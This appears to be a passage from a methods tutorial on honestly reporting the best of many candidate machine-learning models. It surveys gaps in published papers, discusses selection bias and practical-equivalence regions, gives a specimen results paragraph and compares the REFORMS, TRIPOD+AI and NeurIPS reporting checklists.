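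The researcher should keep the dropped candidates in the hierarchical model, with larger standard errors because they were scored on fewer cases. In the race above, the 500 survivors average 0.818 on the two folds used to select them, but their true average is 0.804 because selection favoured lucky scores. If the model were fitted to the survivors alone, some of that luck would inflate its estimate of their average quality, and it would shrink the winner towards a centre that is too high.

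## What to report

To check a claim about the best of many models, a reader needs to know how many candidates there were, how they scored and how the researcher chose among them. Many published papers omit at least one of these.

### What published papers leave out

Gardner and Brooks surveyed 87 experiments on predicting student success in MOOCs (their other 2018 paper counts 86). In 51 of them, the researchers compared several models without any statistical test. Another 24 compared no models or were purely explanatory, five used a t-test, and five used some other significance test. These numbers add up to only 85, but even if the two missing experiments both used a test, more than 80% of the experiments that compared models used none.

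None of the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, although fewer than one experiment in five involved only one or two models. In about another fifth, the researchers didn't report how many models they compared. One experiment had at least 1,400 models, and another, probably the study by Taylor and colleagues, had over 10,000.

In 20 experiments (23%), the researchers never mentioned tuning. They may have used default settings, but if they tuned by hand or with automatic software, they tried more candidate models than a reader would think. In nine others, they tuned by hand without giving a repeatable procedure. No paper included the scores from individual folds, so readers can't redo the comparison with a better method.

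Surveys in other fields have found similar gaps. *A review of machine learning in toxicology* (Kappenberg, Stolte and colleagues, 2026) covers 96 papers from 2022 to 2024 on predicting whether a substance is toxic. The number of fitted models ranged from 1 to 3,420 per paper, and the reviewers couldn't work it out for four papers. More than 20 papers contained nothing about tuning. *The role of hyperparameters in machine learning models and how to tune them* (Arnold, Biedebach and colleagues) covers 64 papers in three leading political science journals. Only 13 gave both the final hyperparameters and how the researchers tuned them.

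*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much such omissions matter, using 347 papers from a 2023 conference. Some of the papers were on classifying medical images and others on segmenting them, which means marking out an organ or a tumour. More than 80% claimed that a new method outperformed earlier ones, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers included a significance test.

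The estimated probability that a paper's top method was not really better than the runner-up was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and above 30% in 58%. With the flat prior used, this probability can't exceed 50%, which would mean a tie, so many of the claimed improvements were only a little more likely than not to be real. The median lead in accuracy was 0.01 and the median test set had 500 images, so a typical lead came from about five images. Confirming a lead of that size would take at least 4,000 images.

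The researchers didn't have the raw results, so they used other datasets to estimate how often two models are right on the same images. Their conclusions held when they varied this estimate. A flat prior also doesn't account for how many methods each team tried before publishing, so the true probabilities may well be higher.

### What a report should contain

| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
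| Number of candidates scored, including abandoned ones | It determines how large a lead luck alone would produce |
| Search space and search method | An adaptive search can inflate scores more than a random one |
| Rule for choosing the winner | The bias depends on which data and which metric the researcher used to choose |
| Validation score and fresh-data score, side by side | The difference is a rough measure of selection-induced bias |
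| An interval that allows for selection | The ordinary interval around the winner's validation score is usually too high |
| The family of best models, with posterior probabilities | A user may prefer another member for reasons other than accuracy |
| The ROPE and the reason for its width, fixed before the search | A researcher who sets the width afterwards can pick the verdict |
| The prior | A borderline verdict can depend on it |
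| Results for other widths | Readers have different costs |
| Every candidate's score on every fold | Other researchers can apply their own test, prior or ROPE |

Counting the candidates is hard because every way of preparing the data that the researcher tried counts too. A workable rule is to count every version whose validation score the researcher saw, even if it was dropped soon after. If every score is logged automatically, the researcher doesn't have to remember them. Without a log, a rough count is still useful, because the bias grows slowly with the number of candidates.

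Reporting only the best model also hides how close the others came. *A systematic review of machine learning-based prognostic models for acute pancreatitis* found six studies that built several models on the same data and presented only the "best performing" one.

Another reason to report how the data were prepared is that these steps are part of the model, as Sauer and colleagues point out. If the researcher filled in missing quiz scores with the average from the training data, anyone who uses the model on a new student with a missing score has to fill in the same average. Without that number, they can't apply the model as the researcher tested it.

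The search behind each rival model matters as much as the search behind the new one. Arnold and colleagues trained four algorithms to detect reports of electoral violence in tweets. They scored each one by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true reports that a model finds with the share of its alerts that are correct. On tweets from Venezuela, naive Bayes scored 0.308 after tuning, ahead of an untuned random forest (a vote of many decision trees) at 0.237 and an untuned support vector machine at 0.080. Once tuned, those two scored 0.479 and 0.465. A researcher who tuned only naive Bayes would have wrongly ranked it above the other two.

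Tuning also lowered the score on unseen tweets in three of the 12 combinations of country and algorithm. The drops could be due to overtuning or chance, and fold-level scores would help readers judge which.

Researchers should publish those scores with the paper rather than offer them on request. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, cites a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share data on request. For 93% of the papers, they did not share it. Gardner and Brooks's 46,080 scores would fit in a small spreadsheet, and average scores per fold reveal almost nothing about individual students, so privacy is rarely a reason to withhold them.

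### Choosing one model from the family

A family of best models may include many models, but a college can usually run only one. The researcher should decide before the search which other qualities matter and in what order, for the same reason as with the ROPE.

Speed is easy to measure, and its importance depends on the use. A bank that scores loan applications while customers wait needs fast predictions, but a college that lists at-risk students once a week doesn't. Interpretability is harder to measure. The name of the algorithm is a poor guide to it, because a decision tree with six branches is easy to follow and one with 600 isn't.

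Stability is how little a model's predictions change when the training data change. Researchers can measure it by retraining each member of the family on, say, 100 bootstrap samples and counting how often each student's prediction flips. *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (Collins, Moons et al., 2024) asks researchers to describe any such check. Stability and interpretability can conflict, because a single decision tree is easier to interpret than a vote of many trees but often changes more when a few training cases change.

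Models with the same accuracy can also give different predictions for the same person. Kapoor and colleagues call this predictive multiplicity and mention it as a reason to look beyond accuracy. The single tree and the vote of 500 trees are almost equally accurate, but they give different predictions for 128 of the 2,000 students. Whether each of those 128 students gets a warning therefore depends on which model the college chooses, and the college should check whether either model makes more mistakes for some groups of students than for others.

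An older method for choosing a simple model is the one-standard-error rule, which Leo Breiman and colleagues introduced in their 1984 book on decision trees. The researcher adds one standard error to the lowest cross-validated error and picks the simplest candidate whose error is below that total. Like a ROPE, the rule gives up a little accuracy for simplicity. But its margin depends on the amount of data, while the width of a ROPE depends on what users care about.

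The vote of 500 trees has an accuracy of 0.806 on 2,000 students, with a standard error of 0.009. The single tree's accuracy, 0.803, is within one standard error of that, so the one-standard-error rule selects the single tree. With 100,000 students and the same accuracies, the standard error would be 0.0013 and the rule would exclude the single tree, although using it would still lower accuracy by only 0.003. With 200 students, the standard error would be 0.028 and the rule would allow a tree with an accuracy of 0.78.

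The rule also works poorly for a large search because it starts from the winner's inflated score and uses the standard error of one score, not of the difference between two. In the running example, the winner scores 0.829 and the cut-off is about 0.821, so only about 11 of the 1,000 equally accurate candidates qualify, and the simplest candidate is unlikely to be one of them. The rule is still better than always taking the top scorer and needs no special software, but a researcher who can justify a ROPE should use one instead.

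### A specimen results paragraph

A typical paper would report the result of the running example like this:

> Our best model achieves an accuracy of 0.829, outperforming the previous best of 0.81.

Suppose that the researcher also has 2,000 new students and planned in advance to recommend the simplest member of the family. A fuller version would be:

> We scored 1,000 candidates on the same 2,000 validation students. The candidates combined 20 feature sets, including four that we abandoned during the search, with 50 algorithm settings each. A boosted-tree model had the highest validation accuracy, 0.829, which is about what we would expect from the best of 1,000 candidates if all had a true accuracy of 0.80. Before the search, we set a region of practical equivalence of 0.01, because the college would not change models for a smaller gain. We fitted a hierarchical model to all 1,000 scores,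 with flat priors on the average and spread of the true accuracies. Under this model, the winner's estimated accuracy is about 0.80, and every other candidate has a probability above 0.95 of being within 0.01 of the winner. All candidates also pass this 0.95 threshold with a region of 0.02, but some low-scoring candidates fail it with 0.005. As planned, we recommend the simplest candidate that is practically equivalent to the winner, a logistic regression on five features. After fixing this choice, we scored both models once on 2,000 new students. The logistic regression scored 0.799 (95% interval 0.781 to 0.817; validation score 0.802) and the boosted trees scored 0.801 (0.784 to 0.818). We found no evidence that either improves on the published accuracy of 0.81. The supplement contains every candidate's validation results.

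The boosted trees' score fell by 0.028 on the new students, while the logistic regression's fell by only 0.003. The researcher chose the logistic regression for its simplicity, so there is no particular reason to think luck raised its validation score.

If there are no new students to test the models on, the researcher could report the Bonferroni interval around the winning model's validation score alongside the hierarchical model's estimate. The figures in the specimen assume that the candidate models' errors are independent.

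### What fuller reporting costs

The extra analysis takes little computing, because one hierarchical model covers all the candidates and the same posterior draws give the results for other widths of the equivalence region. It is harder to get a score free of selection bias, because the researcher has to either hold out 2,000 students who could have helped with training or run nested cross-validation, which takes more computing.

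The specimen is also more than ten times as long as the sentence it replaces. If a paper has a page limit, the prior, the search space and the results for other widths can go in an appendix, but the number of candidates and the score on fresh data should stay next to the main result.

A more serious drawback is that many comparisons will be inconclusive, as most were in the tutorial by Benavoli and colleagues. Researchers may worry that reviewers will see this as a weak result. Gardner and Brooks suggest that reviewers don't expect rigorous evaluation, and that authors may fear it would hurt their chances of publication by revealing "insignificant" results. They consider this a likely explanation but have no data on it. A report can still satisfy reviewers who want one model by recommending one, as the specimen does with the logistic regression.

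Reporting this way can't satisfy reviewers who want an improvement when there isn't one. If only some researchers do it, their 0.80 will look worse than a competitor's inflated 0.829. Journals and conferences can reduce this disadvantage by asking everyone to do it.

### What the guidelines require

Two general checklists cover much of what to report. REFORMS has 32 items, which 19 researchers from several fields agreed on. According to Princeton University's *REFORMS* page, *Science Advances* published the paper in 2024. TRIPOD+AI, also from 2024, has 27 items and replaces a 2015 checklist for medical prediction models. The table compares the expanded TRIPOD+AI checklist with Kapoor and colleagues' *REFORMS checklist template* and its attached guidelines.

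| Point | REFORMS | TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Describe every model trained during the study | Describe every model-building step for each model |
| Search | Give the values tried, why they are reasonable, the search method and the final settings | State which hyperparameters the researchers tuned, and how |
| Choice of model | Give the criteria | Give the criteria |
| Honest score | Explain how the researchers split the data | State whether internal validation repeated the tuning, and which data produced each score |
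| Uncertainty | Give an estimate for each metric and justify the method | Give confidence intervals for all performance measures |
| Comparisons | Name any statistical test and justify its assumptions | Explain the method and the criteria for judging one model superior |
| Plan made beforehand | No item | Say where to find the protocol, or that there is none, and explain notable departures from it |

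Neither checklist has an item for the total number of candidates, an interval that allows for selection, a ROPE or a prior. A researcher could report the ROPE under TRIPOD+AI's criteria for superiority. An ordinary interval around the selected model's validation score would meet TRIPOD+AI's wording on confidence intervals, but a referee using REFORMS could object that such an interval is not valid after selection. Kapoor and colleagues leave it to authors and referees to decide which REFORMS items are relevant to a study.

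Conference checklists are shorter. Authors submitting to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, state in its 2025 checklist whether they have given the data splits, the hyperparameters and how they chose them, and whether they report error bars or significance tests. They can answer no if they explain why. They should also disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the published experiments, for example on failed runs. This item comes closest to covering abandoned candidates, but computing time doesn't show how many there were.

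Some evidence suggests that checklists change what authors do. Kapoor and colleagues report that about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 came with code and data. In 2019 the conference introduced a checklist that recommended including them, and the share rose to over 75%. Other things may have contributed, and reviewers can check whether code is present far more easily than whether a researcher has counted every abandoned model.
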